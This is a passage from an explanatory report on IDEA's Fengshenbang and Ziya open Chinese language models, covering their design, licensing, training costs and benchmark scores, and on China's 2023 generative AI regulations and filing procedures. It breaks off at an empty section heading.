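# IDEA's Fengshenbang Models, China's Open-Model Ecosystem and Its Generative AI Rules

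## IDEA and its open Chinese-language models before ChatGPT

The International Digital Economy Academy (IDEA) is a research institute in Shenzhen, China, that works on artificial intelligence and other digital technologies. In November 2021 it launched Fengshenbang, a project that publishes AI models, mostly for Chinese, that anyone can download for free. By late summer 2022 the project had 49 models, which *Fengshenbang 1.0* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2022) lists and describes. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in 2023 China's regulators wrote rules for similar services. The models in this section predate both events, so they are the baseline for judging whether the rules changed anything.

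### The institute

The computer scientist Harry Shum (Shen Xiangyang in Mandarin) founded IDEA in 2020. He had joined Microsoft's research arm in 1996, moved to Beijing two years later as a founding member of its Chinese laboratory, and later ran that laboratory, according to HKU's *Harry Shum* profile. At IDEA, he presides over a council, and a principal runs the institute under the council's leadership, according to HTCZ (2023), the government website for IDEA's technology zone.

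IDEA's funding and legal form are less clear. The government of Futian, the Shenzhen district where IDEA has its offices, hosted the institute's 2021 conference, according to IDEA's *HOST ORGANIZATIONS* page for that year. The 2022 page lists the district government and two Shenzhen city bodies as "guiding unit" and IDEA as sponsor. In *企业年金受托管理服务项目招标公告* (2024), a tender notice for a firm to manage IDEA's staff pension fund, the procurement agent 中国远东国际招标有限公司 stated that a supervising department had approved the project and listed government procurement sites among the places of publication. This evidence suggests that IDEA is close to local government but doesn't establish who pays for its research.

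The pension fund is an "enterprise annuity", the kind that Chinese companies set up, whereas staff of state institutions normally have a separate scheme. IDEA may therefore not be an ordinary state institution, but the evidence for this is a single tender. Companies were also involved in the institute. IDEA's *会议手册* (2025), the handbook for its annual conference, records three joint laboratories and nine smaller "CTO Labs" with firms including the property developer Vanke and the delivery company Meituan. These facts are consistent with a mixture of public and company money, but the documents contain no budget.

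Fengshenbang came from IDEA's research centre for Cognitive Computing and Natural Language (CCNL), where engineers, researchers and interns maintained it. Other parts of the institute worked on computer vision, programming languages and the use of low-altitude airspace. The year-by-year history in IDEA's handbook doesn't mention Fengshenbang, but that doesn't mean the project had ended.

### What it means to release a model

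A foundation model is a large neural network that its makers train on broad data and others can then adapt to many tasks. It consists mainly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts gradually to improve the network's predictions. The initial training, called pre-training, is expensive. Fine-tuning then trains the network a little more on examples of one task, such as telling favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones. Fine-tuning requires far less data and computing power than training from scratch, which is the practical reason for publishing foundation models.

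Parameter counts give a rough idea of what hardware a model needs. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a model with 110 million parameters takes about 0.2 gigabytes of memory and runs on an ordinary laptop. One with 1.3 billion takes 2.6 gigabytes, and one with 130 billion takes 260 gigabytes, more than any single graphics card of 2022 could hold. Training needs several times as much memory.

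A developer can offer a model as an online service and keep its parameters, also called weights, private, or publish them as a file. Published weights are called open weights, but their licence may still ban commercial use. IDEA-CCNL licensed the Fengshenbang project under Apache 2.0 on its page at Hugging Face, an American model-sharing site. Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that lets people use, change, redistribute and sell the work, provided that they keep its notices and mark their changes. A company could therefore build a product on a model under these terms without asking IDEA for permission.

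### Forty-nine models, sorted by what people wanted to do

Shum announced Fengshenbang at IDEA's conference on 22 November 2021. The project's stated reasons were that English-speaking researchers dominated work on foundation models, that Chinese, the language with the most native speakers, had no systematic set of resources, and that many users could not afford to run existing models. Fengshenbang consisted of its own models, a software framework for training and adapting them, and a benchmark for comparing them.

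Zhang and colleagues sorted their models by the user's need. Researchers usually sort models by internal design, which is little help to someone who wants to summarise news articles. Each series is named after a character in *Fengshenbang*, the classical Chinese novel about the appointment of gods.

| Series | Purpose | Models in the 2022 list | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erlangshen | Understanding text, e.g. classifying it or finding names in it | 23 | Erlangshen-DeBERTa-v2-710M-Chinese |
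| Randeng | Turning one text into another, e.g. a summary | 11 | Randeng-Pegasus-523M-Summary-Chinese |
| Taiyi | Combining text with images | 6 | Taiyi-CLIP-Roberta-102M-Chinese |
| Yuyuan | Specialist fields, at this point only medicine | 4 | Yuyuan-GPT2-3.5B |
| Wenzhong | Writing new text | 3 | Wenzhong2.0-GPT2-3.5B-chinese |
| Zhouwenwang | Experiments with the company Zhuiyi Technology | 2 | Zhouwenwang-Unified-1.3B |

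The full name of a model follows a fixed pattern of series, design, number of parameters and extra information, so someone who knows the pattern can pick a model from the list without reading its paper. In Erlangshen-Roberta-110M-NLI, "Erlangshen" marks a model for understanding text, "Roberta" is the design, a refinement by Facebook researchers of Google's BERT, and "110M" means 110 million parameters. "NLI" stands for natural language inference, the task on which the team fine-tuned the model after pre-training. In this task, the model is given two sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "the bakery is open" contradicts "every shop in town is shut".

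At least twelve of the 49 models were fine-tuned for a single task (inference, sentiment, similarity or summarising), and several of those shared a design and a size, so there were fewer than 49 separate pre-training runs. Most of the models were also small. Thirty-eight had fewer than a billion parameters, and the largest, Erlangshen-MegatronBert-3.9B-Chinese, had 3.9 billion. Nearly half were for analysing existing text. Only the three Wenzhong models were general-purpose text generators, the kind of model ChatGPT was about to make famous.

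The second part of the project, the Fengshen framework, bundled existing tools for training large networks: Hugging Face's model library, Nvidia's Megatron-LM, PyTorch Lightning and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Zhang and colleagues wrote that it sped up training by 300% over plain PyTorch and could handle models of more than 10 billion parameters, over twice the size of any in their own list. To demonstrate ease of use, they gave a program of a few lines that loads a sentiment model, feeds it the Chinese for "I'm in a bad mood today" and prints a probability for each possible sentiment. The program uses Hugging Face's own library, which many developers already had installed, rather than the Fengshen framework. Publishing models in a format that this library could read probably helped ordinary users more than the framework did.

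The benchmark was still mostly a plan. The team intended to have linguists translate SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tests in English, into Chinese, and promised the paper and leaderboard "soon". A smaller part, a question-answering task that tested models' specialist knowledge, was further along and was already in the programme of NLPCC, a Chinese conference on language processing.

### Inside Erlangshen-MegatronBert-1.3B

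The project's best-known early model adapted Google's BERT to Chinese. BERT is trained to guess hidden tokens (units of text, often a character or part of a word) from the words on both sides. Zhang and colleagues enlarged this design to 1.3 billion parameters using Megatron-LM and made four changes.

Whole-word masking came first. Standard BERT treats each Chinese character as a token, but most Chinese words have two or more characters. If training hides only the second character of 葡萄 (grape), the network can guess it from the first, because 葡 hardly occurs in any other common word. The network then learns spelling instead of meaning. Whole-word masking hides both characters, so the network has to predict them from the rest of the sentence.

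Ordinary training hides words at random, so much of it goes to particles and other filler. With knowledge-based dynamic masking, the team tried to hide the parts of a passage that carry more meaning, but it gave no details of how it chose them.

For the third change, the team replaced one of BERT's two training exercises with sentence-order prediction, which came from a later Google model called ALBERT. In BERT's exercise, the network receives two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first or came from somewhere else, which it can often do by detecting a change of topic. In sentence-order prediction, the two passages are always consecutive, and the network predicts whether they are in the right order or swapped. Because the topic is the same either way, the network has to learn how one sentence leads to the next.

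The last change was to the network itself and had nothing to do with Chinese. BERT passes its input x through a stack of layers, each of which computes some function F and rescales the numbers to keep them in a sensible range, a step called normalisation. In BERT's arrangement the rescaling comes last:

output = Norm(x + F(x))

With pre-layer normalisation it comes first, and x also travels on untouched:

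output = x + F(Norm(x))

The team switched because, under the original arrangement, the training error rose abnormally fast as the models grew. Engineers elsewhere had fixed the same problem in large networks the same way.

On 10 November 2021, twelve days before the project's public launch, the model ranked first on FewCLUE, a set of Chinese tests that give a model only a handful of examples of each task. By the project's account, it beat the human score on two of the tests, one on filling in missing idioms and the other on classifying news. In January 2022 it led ZeroCLUE, the version with no examples. In August 2022 the project counted 4,500 downloads a month, and it believed the model had been the largest openly published Chinese BERT when it was released.

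All these figures come from the project itself. A first place shows the model's rank on one day but not its margin, and download counts include repeat and automated downloads, so 4,500 downloads a month could come from far fewer people. Zhang and colleagues also did not test the four changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the adaptations to Chinese and how much from the model's size. The figures do support the more modest conclusion that the model was competitive among Chinese systems of its day and that some people outside IDEA were using it.

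### What Fengshenbang borrowed

Most of the model designs in IDEA's catalogue came from American laboratories: BERT, T5 and PEGASUS from Google, RoBERTa and BART from Facebook, DeBERTa from Microsoft, and GPT-2 and CLIP from OpenAI. IDEA took most of its training text from the WuDao Corpora, a large collection of Chinese text that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, had released in 2021. It trained most of its Erlangshen and Randeng models on a 180-gigabyte version of this collection, and two of the three Wenzhong models on a 300-gigabyte version. The medical Yuyuan models were trained on PubMed, an index of biomedical papers whose abstracts are in English, so "Chinese-language" does not quite describe the whole catalogue.

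IDEA also built some models from weights that others had trained. For its two Randeng-T5 models, it took Google's multilingual model mT5, retrained the vocabulary for Chinese and English only, and then trained the network further on WuDao text. This method, called continued pre-training, takes much less compute than training from scratch, and IDEA used it again for its Ziya models in 2023.

Taiyi-CLIP is the clearest example of IDEA building a model from existing parts. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for captions, trained to give matching pictures and captions similar numerical descriptions. IDEA joined OpenAI's image network to an existing Chinese language model, chinese-roberta-wwm, and trained only the language model. The captioned images came from two public Chinese datasets, Noah-Wukong from Huawei's researchers and Zero from a team at the internet company Qihoo 360.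 Zhang and colleagues knew of no other open Chinese CLIP on Hugging Face at the time.

IDEA used the same method for its first image generator, Taiyi-Stable-Diffusion-1B-Chinese, in the autumn of 2022. It took Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images from English descriptions, froze the image-generating part, and trained a Chinese text encoder to guide it. Stable Diffusion's licence prohibits a list of harmful uses and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep those prohibitions, so IDEA released this model under those terms instead of Apache 2.0. The project's overall licence therefore doesn't apply to every model in it.

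### Scale, access and purpose beside other Chinese models

IDEA's models were much smaller than the largest Chinese models. WuDao 2.0, which BAAI announced in June 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters, about 450 times as many as Fengshenbang's largest model. Those figures somewhat overstate the gap, because WuDao 2.0 was a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Its weights alone would still fill about 3.5 terabytes, and hardly anyone outside a supercomputing centre could have run it. BAAI built it to show what Chinese institutions could do at that scale.

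Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, working with BAAI, produced CPM-2 in the same year, with 11 billion parameters in one version and 198 billion in a mixture-of-experts version. In August 2022 Tsinghua and Zhipu, a company that grew out of the university, released GLM-130B, a Chinese-English model with 130 billion parameters. Both teams shared their weights only with people who applied for them, and GLM-130B's licence allowed only non-commercial research.

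Like IDEA, these teams considered users who had little hardware. CPM-2 came with software for running its largest version on a single graphics card, and GLM-130B's developers compressed their model to fit on four high-end gaming cards. Tsinghua adapted one very large general model to run on smaller machines, while IDEA offered dozens of small models, many of them already fine-tuned for a specific task.

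In 2021 Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, reported versions of its M6 model with up to 10 trillion parameters, which it did not release. It also published the weights of much smaller models. On 3 November 2022 it opened ModelScope, a Chinese platform for sharing models, with more than 300 available. ModelScope's purpose was the closest in China to Fengshenbang's. It was several times larger, but it gathered models from many teams, whereas Fengshenbang was one centre's own catalogue.

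Before ChatGPT, then, IDEA stood out only among research institutes, for the breadth and ease of use its researchers had aimed for. Its licence terms mattered at least as much to businesses, because a small firm could download an Erlangshen model, fine-tune it and sell the result, none of which GLM-130B's terms allowed. IDEA led on scale only within narrow classes, such as the largest open Chinese BERT. The evidence for ease of use is also thinner than the evidence for breadth. It consists of the project's design and one download figure, with no study of what users did with the models.

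The catalogue was based on the assumption that each kind of task needs its own model. ChatGPT, which was released 27 days after ModelScope, could summarise, classify, translate and answer questions on request, without the user having to fine-tune it.

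## The Ziya models and the Chinese open releases that followed ChatGPT

IDEA responded to ChatGPT with Ziya, a general-purpose model that can translate, summarise, write code and do arithmetic. IDEA launched it on 17 May 2023, according to the project history in ecosyste.ms' *Fengshenbang-LM*, five and a half months after ChatGPT. Ziya had 13 billion parameters, over three times as many as the largest model in the 2022 catalogue. IDEA built it on LLaMA, a mostly English model that Meta had released to researchers in February 2023. This cost less than training a model from scratch, but it meant that IDEA could not offer Ziya on the permissive terms of its earlier models.

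### From LLaMA to Ziya

IDEA described its method in the model card *Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1* (IDEA-CCNL), the page that accompanies the model's files. The first step was to enlarge the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens that a model can read and write. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 entries but only several hundred Chinese characters. *Ziya2* (Gan, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Ziya's successor, explains that LLaMA splits most other characters into two to four tokens. At two tokens per character, LLaMA's limit of 2,048 tokens leaves room for about 1,000 Chinese characters. IDEA added more than 7,000 common characters, for a total of 39,410 entries. When it made a similar change for Ziya2, it measured a 34% gain in efficiency on 10 gigabytes of Chinese text.

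IDEA then continued LLaMA's pre-training on 110 billion tokens. The Chinese text came from the WuDao Corpora and IDEA's own collection, and the English text from web pages, books, Wikipedia and code. Keeping English text guards against "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Before training, IDEA removed duplicates and low-quality text and applied a "sensitive topic" filter, though the card does not list the topics.

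A second card, IDEA-CCNL's *Ziya-LLaMA-13B-Pretrain-v1*, compares the model before and after this stage. On IDEA's own multiple-choice tests in Chinese, without worked examples, the score rose from 30% to 44% in geography and from 34% to 42% in history. In mathematics it rose only from 29% to 31%, and with five worked examples it did not change. The extra text seems to have improved the model's knowledge of China more than its reasoning. Its English mostly held up, although its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 33% to 25%.

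At this point the model could continue a text but had not learned to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, IDEA trained it on about 5.3 million examples of requests and good responses, ordered from easy to hard. About two million were Chinese-English translations. Another two million came from collections such as Alpaca and BELLE, whose creators had generated them with OpenAI's models, so Ziya was partly trained to imitate those models.

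The last stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare alternative answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. IDEA wanted this stage to reduce invented facts and unsafe answers. It added signals, including feedback from AI and rule-based rewards, to make up for weaknesses in the standard algorithm. It also published a reward model with 7 billion parameters that other teams could use in their own training.

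### What the adaptation cost

A common rule of thumb puts the work of training at six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters afterwards. For Ziya's continued pre-training, that gives:

6 × 13 billion × 110 billion ≈ 8.6 × 10²¹ operations

IDEA-CCNL used 160 Nvidia A100 processors and reported 118 trillion operations per second on each, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ per second in total. At that speed, training would take 5.3 days, whereas IDEA reported 8 days. This estimate is approximate, but the machine crashes, software bugs and sudden jumps in training error that IDEA mentioned probably account for much of the gap.

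Eight days on 160 processors is 30,720 processor-hours, which would cost about $61,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour. Meta had trained the original LLaMA-13B on a trillion tokens, and IDEA needed only about a ninth as many operations to adapt it. The cost estimate leaves out salaries, data cleaning, failed experiments and the two later stages. Even so, a mid-sized institute could afford to adapt a model of this size if another organization had already paid to train the base model.

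### Delta weights and Meta's licence

Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, barred commercial use, and did not let recipients pass the weights on. Publishing Ziya's full weights would have meant distributing a modified copy of LLaMA, so IDEA published delta weights, the numerical difference between the two models. If a parameter was 0.52 in LLaMA and 0.55 in Ziya, the published file contained 0.03, and a user needed LLaMA's weights to recover Ziya's value.

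To rebuild Ziya, a user had to obtain LLaMA-13B, convert it to Hugging Face's format, download Ziya's delta weights and run a script that added them to LLaMA's weights. The rebuilt model took up about 26 gigabytes. IDEA-CCNL's *Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1.1* lists checksums, short codes that let users confirm their rebuilt files were correct.

The rebuilt model was still subject to Meta's ban on commercial use, which IDEA repeated in the model card. But the licence tag in the model's repository, IDEA-CCNL's *Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1* (2023), is GPL-3.0, a software licence that permits commercial use, possibly because Meta had published LLaMA's code under that licence. Regardless of the tag, IDEA could not grant rights to the weights that Meta had not given it, so Ziya's users lacked the commercial freedom that Apache 2.0 had given users of the Erlangshen models.

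Renmin University in Beijing handled its YuLan models in the same way. On 2 August 2023 it published a 65-billion-parameter model built on LLaMA and two 13-billion-parameter models built on LLaMA 2, which Meta had released two weeks earlier under a licence that allowed redistribution. The university published only the weight differences for the first model but the full weights for the other two. Renmin University of China's *YuLan-Chat* gives licence limits as the reason. The same team released all three models on the same day under the same Chinese law, so Meta's licence, not Chinese regulation, explains the use of weight differences. The university still restricted the whole project to academic use, although the LLaMA 2 licence allowed most commercial use.

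### Later releases

IDEA spent the rest of 2023 improving Ziya and making specialised versions:

- After May 2023 (exact date unknown): Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1.1. IDEA-CCNL changed the mix of fine-tuning data and the reinforcement learning, and reported better accuracy, mathematics and safety.
- 5 June 2023: Ziya-BLIP2-14B-Visual-v1, a version that accepts images, which ecosyste.ms also lists.
- 14–19 July 2023: a writing model, to judge by the upload history of IDEA-CCNL's *Ziya-Writing-LLaMa-13B-v1* (2023).
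- 8 September 2023: a programming model with 15 billion parameters. The repository of IDEA-CCNL's *Ziya-Coding-15B-v1* (2023) lists its design as that of BigCode, an international open project, instead of LLaMA.
- By 3 November 2023: a larger programming model, IDEA-CCNL's *Ziya-Coding-34B-v1.0* (2023).
- November 2023: Ziya2-13B-Base, the successor to the original Ziya.
- 1 December 2023: SUS-Chat-34B, a joint release with the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen.
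- 23–25 January 2024: an image generator for Chinese and English prompts, IDEA-CCNL's *Taiyi-Stable-Diffusion-XL-3.5B*, under Apache 2.0.

The partners built SUS-Chat by fine-tuning Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, whereas the main Ziya models had relied on Meta's. According to SUSTech's *SUS-Chat* (2023), the model ranked second on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models four days after its release and beat every model with fewer than 70 billion parameters. The university first released it under 01.AI's own licence, and the repository, SUSTech's *SUS-Chat-34B*, later switched to Apache 2.0.

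### Ziya2 and its data

Ziya2 kept the size of the first Ziya but started from LLaMA 2 and added 700 billion tokens, over six times as many as before. Gan and colleagues argued that other developers paid too much attention to the size of their models and too little to the quality of their text, so they built a five-step process for cleaning it:

1. They kept only Chinese and English text, converted traditional characters to simplified ones, and removed emoticons and invisible symbols.
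2. They scored each text with small language models that they had trained on Wikipedia. Text that these models found easy to predict counted as good, and the team discarded the worst 40%.
3. They applied more than 30 rules on length, format and offensive content.
4. They removed duplicates, first by web address, then by exact match, and finally by close similarity.
5. They checked 1% of the result automatically and had people read 1,000 samples. If too many failed, the team tightened the earlier steps and tried again.

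The last step included a search for "political, explicit, violent, or similar content". This is one of the few places where IDEA named a kind of text it screened out, although the paper does not define "political".

Training then ran in three stages. The first used about 650 billion tokens of general text and code. The second used about 30 billion tokens, mostly exercises with answers, plus an equal amount of first-stage text to preserve the model's English. The third used 0.1 billion tokens from MetaMath, a collection of reworded mathematics problems, plus the same amount from each earlier stage. By the same rule of thumb, the whole run would take at least 48 days on 80 A100s at a reported 163 trillion operations per second each. The team also changed the number format used in training, because the old one could not represent large enough values and had caused a jump in the first Ziya's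 training error.

The scores below, in per cent, come from Gan and colleagues, who ran all the models through the same testing software.

| Test | Ziya-13B | LLaMA2-13B | Ziya2-13B | Baichuan2-13B | ChatGLM2-6B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge, English) | 43.9 | 55.7 | 61.4 | 59.2 | 47.9 | 68.5 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, Chinese) | 31.1 | 37.9 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
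| C-Eval (exams, Chinese) | 29.0 | 35.0 | 58.8 | 58.1 | 51.7 | 51.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 18.0 | 28.8 | 68.5 | 52.8 | 28.9 | 57.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 3.1 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.0 | 15.2 | 28.9 | 17.1 | 9.2 | 52.4 |

The first Ziya scored 29% on C-Eval, only slightly above the roughly 25% that guessing would earn on the test's four-choice questions. It did worse in Chinese than an unmodified LLaMA 2, and far worse than ChatGLM2, a Chinese model half its size.

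Ziya2 was a real improvement. In Chinese, it beat GPT-3.5-turbo and roughly matched Baichuan2, which Baichuan had trained from scratch on 2.6 trillion tokens. The mathematics result deserves less weight because MetaMath's creators had made their problems by rewording the training questions of GSM8K and MATH, the two tests on which IDEA reported its results. Gan and colleagues acknowledged that the model might have learned the format of the questions instead of getting better at mathematics.

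They also tried to measure which qualities of text matter most. They trained separately on data from each stage, took 84 measurements of the error L on test material, and fitted this formula:

L = D^(−0.06) + 0.31

D = (1.66 × coherence + 1.98 × readability + 0.70 × similarity) × V + 1.24 × 10¹⁰

V is the number of tokens, and the three qualities run from 0 to 1, where "similarity" means resemblance to the test questions. A larger D means a smaller error, so the formula implies that clear, grammatical text helps more than text that resembles the test. The evidence is thin because the 84 measurements came from only three datasets, so coherence and readability each took just three values. The formula also gives a second-stage token a value about 3% lower than a first-stage token for CMMLU, although the second stage raised the model's scores more with far fewer tokens. Prediction error and test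 scores are different measures, but the mismatch is a reason not to choose training data by this formula.

### Chinese models with their own bases

While IDEA was adapting Meta's models, other Chinese developers were publishing models they had trained from scratch and could license as they wished. Tsinghua and Zhipu released ChatGLM-6B first. BAAI followed with Aquila-7B in June 2023, according to a list of Chinese open models on ecosyste.ms. Alibaba released Qwen-7B in August.

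| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters | Base | Terms for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | Tsinghua and Zhipu | 14 March 2023 | 6.2 billion | Own (GLM) | Research only at first; free commercial use after registration from July 2023 |
| Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1 | IDEA | 17 May 2023 | 13 billion | LLaMA | Delta weights, no commercial use |
| Aquila-7B | BAAI | June 2023 | 7 billion | Own | BAAI's licence, commercial use allowed |
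| ChatGLM2-6B | Tsinghua and Zhipu | 25 June 2023 | 6 billion | Own (GLM) | Commercial use by written permission; free after registration from July 2023 |
| Qwen-7B | Alibaba | 3 August 2023 | 7 billion | Own | Commercial use allowed; separate permission above 100 million monthly users |

Ziya was the largest of the five models, and by the end of that summer it was the only one that businesses could not use. Before ChatGPT, by contrast, IDEA had offered freer terms than Tsinghua and Zhipu. Ziya2 resolved much of the licensing problem in November, but businesses could already use several Chinese models, some from companies with far more computing power than IDEA.

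### Where the projects went

The latest known Fengshenbang model is the Taiyi image generator from January 2024. The project's code last changed on 13 August 2024, according to an ecosyste.ms record updated in April 2025. In June 2026, IDEA-CCNL's Hugging Face page still carried a promise to announce the Fengshenbang benchmark "in the next few months". This suggests that the project went dormant during 2024, but does not show that IDEA formally closed it.

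At least two of its leaders left for robotics. Kunhao Pan led CCNL's language-model team from 2022 to 2024, then moved to Lionrock AI Lab and in 2025 to X2Robot, also known as X Square Robot, according to his *About Me*. Wang Hao, who had led the Fengshenbang algorithm team, is the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, according to Pandaily's *X Square Robot's Wang Qian* (2026). Pandaily also describes Ziya as one of the earliest trillion-parameter models, which overstates its size by a factor of more than 70. X Square Robot dates from late 2023, so the departures fall around the time of the last releases, but whether they were a cause or a result of the project's decline is unknown.

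IDEA itself put more emphasis on computer vision and robots. In its 2025 conference handbook, IDEA described 2023 as the year when language models swept the world while it demonstrated the potential of vision with a system that could count grains of rice. The conference speakers included the heads of IDEA's centres for vision and robotics, finance, software and multimodal AI, but nobody from CCNL. In the conference programme, IDEA (2025) presented DINO-X, a model that finds objects in images, as the starting point for a "robot brain".

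The other developers in the table kept publishing models, and on looser terms. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Zhipu released GLM-5, with 744 billion, under the equally permissive MIT licence. Neither licence includes the registration requirement or user limit of the 2023 terms. BAAI moved towards images and robotics. In 2025 it published the weights of Emu3.5, which handles images and text together, and RoboBrain 2.0, which plans a robot's actions.

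IDEA's open work also continued, but on a smaller scale and mostly in vision. In 2023 its researchers published the weights of Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description. They offered its stronger successors, including DINO-X, only as an online service. In October 2025 they released Rex-Omni, an open object detector with 3 billion parameters built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL.

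## What China's generative AI rules cover and how filing works

IDEA released Ziya on 17 May 2023, a week after the public consultation on China's generative AI rules closed. The final rules, known as the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August. They apply to services that the public can use and exempt organisations that develop models without offering such a service. They don't mention published weights, but the more natural reading is that publishing weights alone is not a service.

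### Three regulations in eighteen months

The Interim Measures were the third layer of regulation. The first was a set of provisions on recommendation algorithms, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and three other agencies, which took effect on 1 March 2022. These provisions also cover algorithms that generate content (DigiChina, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). They created algorithm filing, which requires the provider of a service that could influence public opinion to send the CAC details of its algorithm, including a self-assessment, within 10 working days of launch. If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number. A provider that ignores a warning to file can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000).

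The second layer concerns "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using AI to make text, images, sound or video. Officials signed the deep synthesis provisions, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the provisions took effect on 10 January 2023. They already covered systems that answer questions or write text. They added requirements to label synthetic content and check users' identities, and extended algorithm filing to "technical supporters", the organisations that supply technology for someone else's service. They also require a security assessment from anyone who supplies a model that can generate or edit faces or voices, or scenes that might affect national security or China's image.

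The CAC and six other agencies issued the third regulation, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Under Article 9, a provider is responsible, as the producer, for the content its model generates. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The Interim Measures also set requirements for training data and for the foundation models that a provider builds on. All three regulations can apply to the same chatbot.

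### From the April draft to the final text

The CAC's draft of 11 April 2023 was much broader. It applied to anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public, according to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The final text dropped "develops" and added an exemption in Article 2 for industry associations, companies, research institutes, cultural bodies and others that develop or use the technology but haven't offered a generative AI service to the mainland public.

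That list includes almost every kind of organisation, so an organisation's type does little to determine whether the rules apply. PwC criticised the drafting as imprecise, pointing out that a service not offered to the public falls outside the rules whoever provides it. A bank that gives a chatbot only to its staff does not have to comply, but a research institute that opens the same chatbot to the public does. IDEA is therefore not exempt simply because it is a research institute, and the rules apply if it offers a service to the public.

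There is some official support for reading the exemption generously. Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* notes that an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account supported exempting internal use and the supply of generative AI from one such organisation to another. The opinion isn't binding, but the CAC probably wouldn't have circulated it if it thought it was wrong.

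Most of the other changes also relaxed the draft. The comparison below draws on Sun and Zeng's account and on *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of training data | Ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve these qualities |
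| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, correct the model and report it, with no deadline |
| Security assessment | Before any public launch | Only for services that might influence or mobilise the public |
| Users' identity | Real-name checks | No requirement in this regulation |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination | Penalties under other laws; where there are none, warnings and correction orders, then suspension |

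Sun and Zeng attribute several of these changes to comments from legal experts, ministry-affiliated research institutes and companies such as Baidu and SenseTime. For model developers, the most important change was the narrower scope. Duan and colleagues concluded that it greatly reduced the burden during development.

### Which services have to file

Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". CAC rules from 2018 apply this phrase to forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, livestreams and similar services, and to any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilize people for a particular activity. A chatbot doesn't clearly fit this list, because it answers each user privately and others see the answers only if the user shares them.

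Lawyers nonetheless read the phrase broadly. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru of the law firm Guantao advise companies that any service providing information to the public might qualify. Their firm helps clients with filings, so it has a commercial reason to recommend caution, but they also cite enforcement. In July 2024 the internet regulator in Chongqing ordered the operators of several websites to stop offering generative AI services that had not completed assessment and filing. Huawei, Xiaomi and other app store operators also require an algorithm filing before listing a generative AI app, so developers who use these stores have to file whether or not the law requires it.

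Duan and colleagues, like Sun and Zeng, stress instead that Article 17 is narrower than its draft version. By 4 September 2023, eleven companies had reportedly received approval for public services, and Sun and Zeng thought some might have filed voluntarily to reduce their risk. The two views are compatible. The text leaves room for a public service that needn't file, but few lawyers would advise a company to take the risk of relying on this.

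### How a filing proceeds

Article 17 mentions only a security assessment and an algorithm filing. In applying it, the CAC has developed the generative AI service filing, which is a separate review of the whole service, and a lighter procedure called registration. The city government of Guangzhou explains the algorithm filing, the generative AI service filing and registration in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies.

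| Procedure | Who uses it | Where it goes | What the applicant submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers that meet the Article 17 test, and technical supporters | The CAC's online filing system | A self-assessment of the algorithm, a signed commitment and a description for publication |
| Generative AI service filing | Public services that meet the same test | The provincial CAC, then the national CAC | A security assessment, user terms, rules for labelling training data, blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts |
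| Registration | Public services that directly call a model already filed | The local CAC | Similar papers, but no security assessment report |

A company with its own chatbot may need both an algorithm filing and a generative AI service filing. For the service filing, it first gets a form from the provincial CAC, assesses its service and prepares the documents. Provincial officials then check the documents and test the service. If they are dissatisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. Once the officials are satisfied, they send the application to the national CAC, which conducts another document check and a technical review. If the application fails there, the company starts over. If it passes, the company receives a filing number and the CAC adds the service to a public list.

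Applicants submit, among other items, two kinds of test account, one with the company's extra moderation switched on and one without. The second kind presumably lets officials see the model's unfiltered answers.

Liu Tianlong's *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025) describes disputes over the legal nature of algorithm filing that have hindered its use in practice. Filing usually means notifying an authority, whereas a licence requires its permission. Algorithm filing is close to notification because a provider can complete it after launch. Generative AI service filing involves two rounds of testing and can end in failure, so it works much more like a licence.

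### What the tests demand

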